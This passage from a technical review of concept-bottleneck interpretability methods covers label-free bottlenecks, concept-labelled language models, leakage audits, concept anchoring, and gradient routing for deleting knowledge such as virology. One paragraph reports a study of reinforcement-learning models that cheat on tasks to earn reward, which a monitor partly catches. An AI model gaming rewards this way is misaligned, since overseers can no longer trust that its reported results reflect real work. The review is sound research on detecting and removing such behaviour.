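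The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
| Original network with few final weights | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |

The bottleneck loses two to five points of accuracy compared with the original network. Part of the loss comes from restricting the final weights. Without that restriction, accuracy on ImageNet rises to 74.09%, but each decision then depends on thousands of small contributions. In one example from Oikarinen and colleagues, the ten largest contributions explain almost none of the decision. With concepts from ConceptNet, accuracy on the birds is only 2.19%, because the database has no useful entries for names like "Groove billed Ani".

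Park's test with shuffled labels showed that high accuracy is weak evidence that such units mean what their names suggest. Oikarinen and colleagues checked the names by asking online workers about all 4,505 units of their ImageNet model. The workers saw the ten pictures with the highest values for a unit and rated whether its name described them, with three ratings per unit. They agreed or strongly agreed 76.4% of the time, compared with 65.2% for neurons of the original network with automatically generated names. Four of the researchers repeated the test without knowing which model each unit came from. They gave an average rating of 3.66 out of 5, compared with the workers' 3.93, but preferred the same model. The ratings cover only the pictures with the highest values, which the similarity measure also favours, so a unit for "a red head" could pass this test even if it missed most red heads.

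The explanations also depend on which list of concepts GPT-3 writes. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the ImageNet list again, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, but the concepts behind individual decisions could be quite different. Some concepts describe a class's surroundings, because GPT-3 was asked to list things found around each class. A model with such concepts may depend on backgrounds by design, whereas Koh and colleagues had hoped that a bottleneck would reduce that dependence.

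Oikarinen and colleagues recommend human labels for specialised fields such as medicine, where CLIP is weak. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead uses a version of CLIP trained on medical images to score concepts that GPT-4o proposes.

### Edits that apply to every input

Correcting a concept value changes only one prediction, but a short list of named final weights also lets people change how the model treats every input. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this with misleading training data, such as pictures of tables that always included a dog. They set the weight of "dog" for "table" to zero and scaled up the other weights to compensate. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy on new pictures without the misleading object from 65.6% to 75.0%, without new data. Retraining on pictures like those in the test reached 85.9%. In the hybrid model, the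 same edit raised accuracy only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the remainder still carried information about the misleading object.

In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers had to find the misleading concepts themselves. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for a class and took 34 seconds to remove an average of 3.65. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. Every participant improved the models on average, and none saw any accuracy figures until the end. This is better evidence that named units are useful than most of the studies of individual corrections provide, although the participants knew more about machine learning than most users would.

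Oikarinen and colleagues made smaller edits to their ImageNet model. For instance, when it mistook a hamper for a shopping basket, they strengthened the link from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and weakened the one to "shopping basket". Five such edits changed 10 of the 4.5 million final weights, corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. They seem to have chosen which edits to keep using the same pictures on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be overstated.

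These edits can't repair a wrong concept value, because the layers below are still an ordinary network. They also can't supply a missing concept. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of two snake species whose patterns are too fine to describe easily in words.

### Concept units in language models

For text, a language model could label the concepts directly, but this is slow for large datasets. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts, so asking about each of 476 concepts for every text would take 266,560,000 questions. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. ChatGPT proposes concepts for each class, and a text's score for a concept is the dot product of their vectors. Scoring the largest datasets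 this way took about 1.6 hours, while an 8-billion-parameter language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

Because these scores are often wrong, Sun and colleagues correct them using the class label:

corrected score = the original score, if it is positive and ChatGPT proposed the concept for the text's own class; otherwise 0

Sun and colleagues then train the language model and its concept units together to match the corrected scores. This training changes the language model itself, so the units are more than probes, unlike those in the label-free image models. A final layer with few weights predicts the class from the units' positive values. Sun and colleagues discard negative values because these could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present.

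The accuracies for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, were:

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |
| Concept units, original scores | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| Concept units, corrected scores | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |

The corrected version is about as accurate as the ordinary model, but the correction also changes what the units mean. Suppose ChatGPT listed "high prices" for negative restaurant reviews, and a positive review says the food was expensive but worth it. The review's score for "high prices" might be 0.4, which the correction sets to 0. Training then makes the unit respond to high prices only in negative reviews. The unit becomes partly a detector of negative reviews, so the improved accuracy is unsurprising. Tests for leakage could miss this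 problem, because they look for information beyond the concept label, and here the label itself contains information about whether the review is positive or negative.

Better labels might have reduced the need for the correction. Sun and colleagues also built a baseline in which the 8-billion-parameter model labelled the concepts in only 1,000 texts per dataset. In their results, this baseline beats their uncorrected version on three of the four datasets, by 2.6 points on the film reviews, although they write that even the uncorrected version significantly outperforms the baseline.

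A few hundred concepts can't determine the next word, so the version of CB-LLM that generates text also has an unsupervised part, the side channel mentioned in the first section. Adversarial training is meant to keep the side channel from counteracting a user's changes. A helper classifier learns to detect the concept in the side channel, while the side channel learns to make the classifier fail. Gao and colleagues explain that training also encourages the model to rely on the concept units as much as possible.

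Sun and colleagues report that the generating model performs as well as an ordinary one and that users can steer it through its units. Their chatbot detects toxic requests and lets users control how it responds, and they also use the units to make a model unlearn unwanted concepts. These demonstrations show that the units influence the text, but they don't show that the concepts are gone from the side channel.

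### Projecting activations onto concepts and back

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, insert concepts into the middle of a language model and let the later layers continue from there. They use no concept labels. To get a concept's vector, they run its name or a description of it through the first part of the model and scale the resulting activations to length one. With these vectors as the rows of a matrix M, the new layer computes

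concept scores = M h, and new activations = M⁺ (M h)

where M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, converts the scores back into activations. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 2), and the vectors for "business" and "economy" are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The scores are 3 and 2.6. Converting them back gives (3, 1, 0), which is the closest that a combination of the two vectors can come to the original. Information in the third number is lost, so everything the later layers receive has passed through the named concepts.

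The later layers then need brief training to imitate the original model's activations. The earlier layers stay fixed, because changing them would make the concept vectors outdated.

Bidusa and Markovitch choose the concepts by searching Wikipedia's category graph, starting from broad categories. The search adds a subcategory if its scores vary more between texts than its parent's scores do, because a concept that scores the same on every text can't help tell them apart. For restaurant and business reviews, the 100 concepts include "Economy", "Pubs" and "Cuisine", but also "Potato museums" and "Islamic art".

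They tested the method on a small sentence-embedding model with six layers and 384 activations per layer. With a newly trained classifier on top, the modified model's accuracy on three text datasets stayed within 0.4 points of the original's, and the two models agreed on 93% to 99% of the texts. With the original model's classifier, accuracy on the Yelp reviews fell from 90.8% to between 87.7% and 89.8%. A layer with 100 random directions would be a useful comparison, because if it did equally well, we could infer little about the concepts from the good accuracy.

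A user steers the model by reducing a concept's score before the layer converts it back. Bidusa and Markovitch reduced the "Economy" score for someone who doesn't care about prices. They show negative reviews complaining about prices that the model then classified as positive, but they don't report how many other reviews' classifications changed.

Overlap between concepts makes such edits hard to predict. In the example above, halving "economy" from 2.6 to 1.3 and leaving "business" at 3 gives new activations of about (3, −0.63, 0). The overlap with "business" contributed 1.8 of the original "economy" score, and only 0.8 was specific to "economy". The overlap still contributes 1.8 while "business" stays at 3, so the specific part falls from 0.8 to −0.5, reversing its sign rather than halving.

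### Comparing machine labels with human ones

If other models choose and label the concepts, there is usually no human label to check the units against. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, therefore used three datasets that already had human or built-in concept labels: computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, celebrity faces and the birds. They compared these labels with those from CLIP, from Grounding DINO, which locates objects that match a phrase, and from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Each entry gives precision, roughly the share of a model's labels that are right, and then recall, roughly the share of the correct labels that it finds:

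| Labelling model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models do poorly on the shapes, which should be easy, and Debole and colleagues suspect this is because artificial pictures differ too much from the models' training data. LLaVA's high precision on the birds may come partly from general knowledge about the species. The question named the bird's species, and the human labels are the same for every bird of a species, so LLaVA could match them without using the picture.

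They then trained bottlenecks on the machine labels and measured leakage. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. For the first concept, then the first two and so on, they fit one linear classifier to the true concept labels and another to the units' values, and compare how well each predicts the answer. Their measure of performance is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The leakage score is

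LEAK = (average of the units' advantage, counting negative values as 0) / (1 − average F1 from true labels)

Suppose there are three concepts, the true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the units give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.85. The units' advantages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, since the negative third difference counts as 0, and they average 0.167. The true labels average 0.667, which is 0.333 below a perfect score, so the leakage score is 0.167 / 0.333, or 0.5.

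In the table below, the answer F1 and leakage come from this study, and the concept AUROC comes from a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 study's concept scores are much lower for most of the same models, some well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the later figures are probably more reliable.

| Source of concept labels | Faces: answer F1 | Faces: concept AUROC | Faces: leakage | Birds: answer F1 | Birds: concept AUROC | Birds: leakage |
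|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, label-free bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

On the faces, the models with machine labels are better at the task, which is to predict the person's gender, but much worse at the concepts. A bottleneck with LLaVA's labels had a leakage score of 0.99, close to the maximum. This may be because the question to LLaVA again included the correct gender, which could influence every concept label.

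The label-free bottleneck for the birds fails even more clearly. Its concept units do no better than guessing, yet it identifies species about as well as the model with human labels. The underlying network had already learned to recognise the species, and 112 weighted sums of its activations can carry that information whatever they are named. This is consistent with the low leakage score, which only counts cases in which the units predict the answer better than the true labels do, because a large enough set of true bird labels identifies the species almost perfectly.

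Oikarinen and colleagues' ratings were more favourable, partly because their pipeline can drop concepts it represents badly. Debole and colleagues had to give all the models the same fixed list to compare them, so the pipeline couldn't drop any concepts. But the automatically generated lists also have faults. Among the concepts generated for birds, Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of birdsong, which no photograph can show.

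The labelling models in this audit are small and old by current standards. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better, at a higher cost.

### Repairing the labels

In November 2026, Park still described CLIP's concept labels as noisy and often incomplete. *Concepts Worth Having* adds a small number of human labels. The idea is that CLIP may be wrong about whether a particular picture shows a concept but still give similar pictures similar vectors. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones, can then extend the human labels to the remaining pictures. It gives a labelled picture at distance d the weight

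exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

up to a constant factor, where the method learns the length ρ from the data. A picture at distance ρ has a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 3ρ has a weight of 0.01. If no labelled picture is close, the method reports high uncertainty, and the developers can ask people about those concepts next.

With 340 labelled examples, between 0.7% and 7% of the training data, the average concept AUROCs were:

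| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three models with machine labels | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, 340 human-labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian process on CLIP, 340 human-labelled examples | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, all human labels | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On three of the four datasets, even an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 human-labelled examples predicted the concepts more accurately than any of the models trained with machine labels for the whole dataset. The Gaussian process was more accurate still, and its predicted probabilities were much closer to the actual frequencies. Simple linear probes fit to the same number of examples did about as well on the faces and skin lesions when both methods used vectors from DINO, a newer vision model. A probe on a good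 existing network is therefore a strong alternative for developers with a few hundred labelled pictures.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, use no human concept labels and instead filter the machine labels. Grounding DINO gives each detected concept a confidence value, and the program accepts those above a threshold. It chooses the strictest threshold that keeps three losses low on a separate calibration set. The losses are high if the accepted concepts match the picture poorly compared with other classes' concepts, cover too little of what the language model proposed for the class, or are too similar to each other. For a target of α and N calibration pictures, the average loss must be at most

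α − (1 − α)/N

With α = 0.2 and N = 400, this is 0.198. If new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, and some threshold satisfies this condition, the expected loss on a new picture is at most 0.2.

That guarantee is mathematically sound, but it doesn't limit the most important error, which is accepting concepts that the picture doesn't show. Adding a concept never increases any of the three losses, even when the concept is wrong, so the guarantee only limits how much the accepted concepts leave out. The program also looks only for concepts that the language model proposed for the picture's class, so the labels partly reveal that class, as with Sun and colleagues' correction.

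### Whose concepts to use

All these methods assume that existing words can describe what a model needs to represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) dispute this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem in which people need to be able to refer to machine concepts and teach machines human concepts. They propose doing both with new words that are general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

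As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes repeated answers more varied. These words make familiar ideas more precise for the model. They also argue that people can learn concepts that only the model has, which is harder to show and would take a different demonstration.

A partial alternative is to take the concepts from the network and name them afterwards. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from a network's activations, then uses a model that handles both pictures and text to describe and score them. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a pool of unnamed features, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, and repeatedly adds the one that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with an ordinary model. It reports that a small vocabulary found this way can be as expressive as a much larger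 fixed one. These methods don't impose a human list of concepts on the network, but the names still come from existing language, so a feature with no good name gets the nearest available description, which is the problem that Hewitt and colleagues raise.

The best reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that language isn't limited to single words. A concept with no word of its own may still have an accurate description, which people can understand without first learning a new word. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, don't discuss their argument but provide some evidence for this reply. They object to fixed lists of concepts because a language model that sees only the class names may miss what distinguishes the actual pictures. In their system, one model writes several descriptions of each picture, a program removes the names of classes and larger categories,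 and a second model identifies the class from the remaining text alone. They report accuracy competitive with bottlenecks that use image features. To find out which phrases mattered, they delete phrases and measure how much the score for the class falls.

This works for everyday objects, birds, food and flowers, which people have long described. It is less convincing for a concept that a network discovers and nobody has ever described, or for Oikarinen and colleagues' snakes. Even there, a new word would help only if people and the model used it for the same thing. Researchers would have to check this as they would check a concept unit, by testing whether people and the model apply it to the same new examples and whether changing it has the effect people expect.

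## Fixing a few concepts in place so that they can be removed

For some safety goals, a developer may only want to be able to delete one concept or body of knowledge, such as virology. The other concepts don't need names, and training can determine how the network represents them. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, choose a direction for a concept before training and pull a few labelled examples towards it. They tested this on colours, with "red" as the concept to remove.

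### Attraction and repulsion

The network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, turns a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers. The network scales these numbers to form a vector z of length one, so only the direction of z carries information. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs the colour from z.

Training minimises a weighted sum of terms. Each experiment uses the first two and some of the others:

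| Term | Formula | Colours it acts on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | squared error of the reconstruction | all | keeps the output accurate |
| Separation | average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs | all | keeps colours from bunching up |
| Anchor | 1 − z · v | labelled | pulls a concept towards the direction v |
| Subspace | sum of squares of z outside the chosen axes | labelled | confines a concept to a few axes |
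| Anti-anchor | max(0, z · u) | all | pushes colours away from the direction u |
| Anti-subspace | sum of squares of z on the reserved axes | all | clears those axes |

The exponent of 100 means that separation only affects colours that nearly coincide. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 add 0.37 to the sum, while two with a similarity of 0.9 add 0.00003.

The direction for red is the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0). A labelled red at z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an anchor loss of 0.4, and training reduces this by turning z towards the axis. An ordinary concept loss would also penalise a blue with a high value on that axis, but the anchor term does not apply to unlabelled colours. The repulsion terms make up for this and need no labels, because they act on every colour, including red. With the first axis reserved, the same labelled red therefore also has an anti-subspace loss of 0.36,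 which pushes it away from the axis.

Fraser and Wielopolski handle this conflict by changing the weights of the terms during training. Repulsion is strong at first, to clear the axis, and the anchor term dominates later. They adjusted these schedules by hand while watching how the colours moved, and found no fixed weights that worked well. Concept whitening also puts a concept on an axis, but it uses labels only to rotate the layer, while Fraser and Wielopolski also use them to train the encoder.

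### The colour experiments

The training colours form a grid of 512, from which the program draws 64 at a time for about 1,500 steps, or 96,064 draws in total. A colour with red, green and blue values r, g and b (from 0 to 1) receives the label "red" with probability

0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸

Pure red therefore gets the label in 8% of its draws and a medium orange (1, 0.5, 0) in 0.8%. On average, 83 draws per network (0.09%) had the label. This percentage understates the labelling effort, because each colour is drawn about 188 times. According to the formula, roughly 30 of the 512 colours (about 6%) should get the label at least once.

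Fraser and Wielopolski tested two ways to remove red. Suppression changes z while the network runs and leaves the weights alone, so it is reversible:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

Pure red, at about (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), which doesn't correspond to any colour in training. If the decoder outputs medium grey, the mean squared error is 0.25.

Ablation permanently sets all the weights into and out of the first axis to zero, and the network then rescales the remaining activations. If the encoder used to output (5, 0.1, 0, 0) for red, it now outputs (0, 0.1, 0, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0, 0) after rescaling. That direction represents some other colour. If the direction is effectively random, the expected error is 1/3.

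The table shows how much each intervention increased the error, in networks with and without the repulsion terms:

| Colour | Suppression, no repulsion | Ablation, no repulsion | Suppression, repulsion | Ablation, repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without repulsion, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had put cyan at the negative end of the same axis. The suppression formula above would erase cyan too, yet cyan survived suppression. A more general formula in the paper's appendix would explain this, because it multiplies the subtraction by max(0, z · v), which is zero for cyan. The network with repulsion had a fifth axis and pushed all colours away from both the first axis and the direction opposite red. This moved cyan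 elsewhere, so ablation left it intact.

Colours close to red suffer too, by design. Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicts the increase in its error. They expected the error after suppression to grow with the square of the similarity, so a shade half as similar would have a quarter of red's error. For ablation they observed a cubic relationship, which they explain only tentatively. The statistic is R², the share of the variation in error that the curve accounts for:

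| Intervention | Reported network | Average over 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression, no repulsion | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Ablation, no repulsion | 0.37 | – |
| Ablation, repulsion | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

The reported networks are the most selective of those that also did well on reconstruction and on organising the colours. Training 60 networks and picking the best is easy when they are this small but not with a large language model, so the average and spread across runs are a better guide to what a developer could expect. Suppression is reliable by that standard, but ablation often isn't.

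The method also worked for a concept that needs more than one axis. In another network, the subspace term confined vivid colours to two axes, where they formed a colour wheel. Ablating both axes raised the error on the vivid colours tested by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white unchanged.

In their conference poster, Fraser and Wielopolski present "no search" as the advantage over finding concepts after training. But they didn't fit a direction for red to an ordinary colour autoencoder, and a probe might have done equally well in such a simple space. They also didn't train a new decoder on the remaining axes to see whether it could recover red. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that unusually small values left after deletion could expose the removed concept. In the example above, the encoder's output for red has a length of 0.1 before rescaling instead of 5.

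### Controlling where a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, designate a place without pulling any activation towards a target. They control which parts of the network learn from which examples. During training, the program works backwards from the loss and calculates a gradient for each activation, which measures how a small change in it would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the example:

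routed gradient at v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ × (routed gradient at u) × ∂u/∂v

Here u runs over the nodes that receive the output of node v, and αᵥᵤ is the mask for that connection. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose a layer's four neurons have gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 for the word "virus", and the mask is (1, 0, 0, 0). The gradients become 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, so among the weights that feed this layer, only those of the first neuron change. The mask doesn't affect the forward calculation, so the later layers still receive all four activations.

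The label on a training example determines which part of the network learns from it, but there is no concept loss, meaning no term that compares a neuron's value with the label. Developers can delete the neurons reserved for a concept such as virology, but a high value in one of them needn't mean that the text is about virology, and no particular value stands for "present" or "absent".

The place can still acquire a recognisable meaning. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to one dimension of its internal state. "California" was then the word whose output vector aligned most closely with that dimension, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although nobody had routed them. The researchers call this absorption. Once a region has learned something useful from the routed examples, it also contributes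 to predictions on related ones, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how to check that a concept is represented in its assigned place and nowhere else. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder that describes each digit with 32 numbers, and routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, which could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An autoencoder trained on only one group produced encodings from which the other group could also be reconstructed, so this separation isn't automatic. The colour experiments don't include a test like this.

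For a more realistic case, they trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 words and word parts, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training they deleted these neurons. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general web text, then tried to bring the knowledge back by training on two virology documents. The figures are losses on predicting the next token (a word or part of one):

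| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Virology, not counting the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone hurt performance on general text slightly more than on virology. Virology suffers more only in the last column, where the loss is 0.182 higher than at the start for virology and 0.032 higher for general text. The probability of the correct token is therefore typically 17% lower for virology and 3% lower for general text. The effect extends beyond the routed words, but a model with this deficit still retains a good deal of virology knowledge.

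### Later versions of routing

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) masks the gradients of the weights instead of the activations. Masking an activation also disturbs the gradients for all earlier layers, and it doesn't protect the weights that carry the layer's output onwards. The paper's method also switches off the designated part for some of the general text, so that the model learns to work without it.

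They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted this part and retrained the model on biology, it took 350 steps to catch up with a model that had never lost the knowledge. A model treated with RMU, which fine-tunes a finished network to scramble its activations on unwanted text, needed only 50. But a model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment also needed 350 steps, so filtering the data made removal just as durable. Routing also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%.

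This method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens of that unlabelled text in the training data. With their method, the model after deletion had only as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

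Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a separate module for each of several subjects, which developers can switch on or off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off modules worked about as well as training on filtered data. When half the data had no labels, a model with modules switched off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A model trained on filtered data matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through, so switching off modules removed more of the ability but still left much of it in place. With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well, which was to train a model without the sensitive subjects and then add a small adapter for each one. However, the adapters interfere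 with each other when several are active.

All these methods must be in place when the model first learns the material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The method adds new experts, trains the router to send hazardous material to them, and lets only those experts learn from it. One test was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. Removing the added experts from the language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on this exam from 80.8% to 32.4%, and its score on a general exam from 80.1% to 77.2%.

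These scores were measured after an extra clean-up with RMU, because some of the knowledge stays in the original parameters. For another model, Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues report the effect of each step separately. Deleting the added experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from the clean-up, which is the same kind of after-the-fact method that routing is supposed to improve on.

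Jin and colleagues also report that ordinary fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's score only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The comparison favours their method, because they fine-tuned their model with the added experts attached and then deleted them, along with whatever the experts had relearned. Someone who fine-tunes the public version doesn't have those experts, so the result mainly applies to developers who train the model further before releasing it.

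Routing can also apply to behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards for solving tasks, in settings where cheating also earned the reward. Whenever a monitor caught an example of cheating, only a set of extra neurons learned from it. Deleting these neurons after training removed nearly all the cheating from a model with 8 billion parameters. The method can fail if what the extra neurons learn from the cheating the monitor catches doesn't carry over to the kinds it misses.

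### What a known location is worth

Finding a concept after training and then removing it can badly damage a model, as Elazar and colleagues showed with grammatical relations in BERT. If the concept has a designated place in the network, developers know which weights to delete, and they can keep a complete version for trusted users. But the model may also have stored the concept elsewhere. Before relying on the deletion, developers still have to check for this by fitting probes to the remaining activations and retraining the model on the removed material.

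Most of the evidence that this could work in large models comes from routing. Unlike routing, anchoring gives developers a direction along which they can weaken a concept temporarily, but the published results are for networks with four or five internal dimensions and a concept that a formula can define. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to be harder, because similarity depends on context and people disagree about labels. It is also unclear whether anyone could tune the schedules by eye in a model with thousands of dimensions.

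Both approaches require developers to know what they will want to remove. Fraser and Wielopolski argue that safety-critical concepts are probably a small fraction of what a large model represents, so anchoring a handful shouldn't interfere with the rest. But developers still have to choose which concepts to anchor, and if a danger becomes apparent only after training, anchoring it requires a new training run. Jin and colleagues' method reduces this problem for knowledge because it works on finished models, but developers still have to recognise the danger and collect examples of it.

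Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes Roland and colleagues' work, warns that dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to remove them cleanly. For example, a model that can explain how vaccines work already has part of what it needs to explain how a virus evades them. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could supply the missing facts in the prompt, and the model could then reason from them using the general biology it still has. Anthropic's article says that none of the company's production models use Roland and colleagues' technique.

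## Steerling-8B: concept units in a language model from the start of training

Anchoring and routing prepare a network to have a few concepts removed. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, gave a language model units for 33,732 named concepts before training it. The company announced the model, which has 8 billion parameters and public weights, in *Steerling-8B* (2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and tested it, so nearly all the evidence comes from the developer.

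Ismail and others had already put concept units into models that generate data instead of classifying it. Their concept bottleneck generative models of 2024 had an unsupervised channel beside the concept units, because a fixed list of concepts can't cover everything a generator has to produce. An extra loss term pushed that channel's vectors toward right angles with the concepts' vectors. In 2025 they extended the approach to protein language models. These models were much smaller than Steerling-8B and had far fewer concepts.

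### Drawing the concepts from documents

Oikarinen and colleagues got their concepts by asking a language model about the classes in a task. A general language model has no such classes, so Madsen and colleagues started from text:

1. They split 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, questions and answers) into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
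2. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases about its subject, purpose and tone. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. A program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how coherent each cluster was, and about 17,000 failed.
4. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained. The developers added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment.
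5. They trained a much smaller model to assign the concepts to text and ran it on the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks with over a trillion tokens.

The concepts include topics such as "academic and commercial publishing" and tones such as "analytical". About 38% are scientific and 8% medical, which reflects the content of the documents rather than a decision about which subjects matter.

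The labels get less accurate at each step. On a scale of 1 to 5 for how well labels fitted their chunks, Mistral gave average ratings of 3.62 to the original tags, 3.50 to the concepts derived from them and 2.94 to the small model's labels on new text. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although their instructions define it as "minimal connection or only surface-level mention". Mistral also wrote the tags and names, so its ratings may repeat its own mistakes. People who rated samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

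### Checking the names with people

A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people would recognise the concepts. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "ballot" makes up 0.5% of the words in chunks about elections and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 50.

Nine people saw such word lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They wrote their own name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

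| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

Mistral's names are therefore at least as good as the names people wrote from the same words. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the list. It also compared names with labelled text, not with the units in Steerling-8B, so a well-named concept could still have a unit that responds to something else.

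### The concept module

Most language models write one token after another. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. At each position, a transformer with 32 layers computes a vector h of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the output layer converts h directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here a concept module first splits h into three parts:

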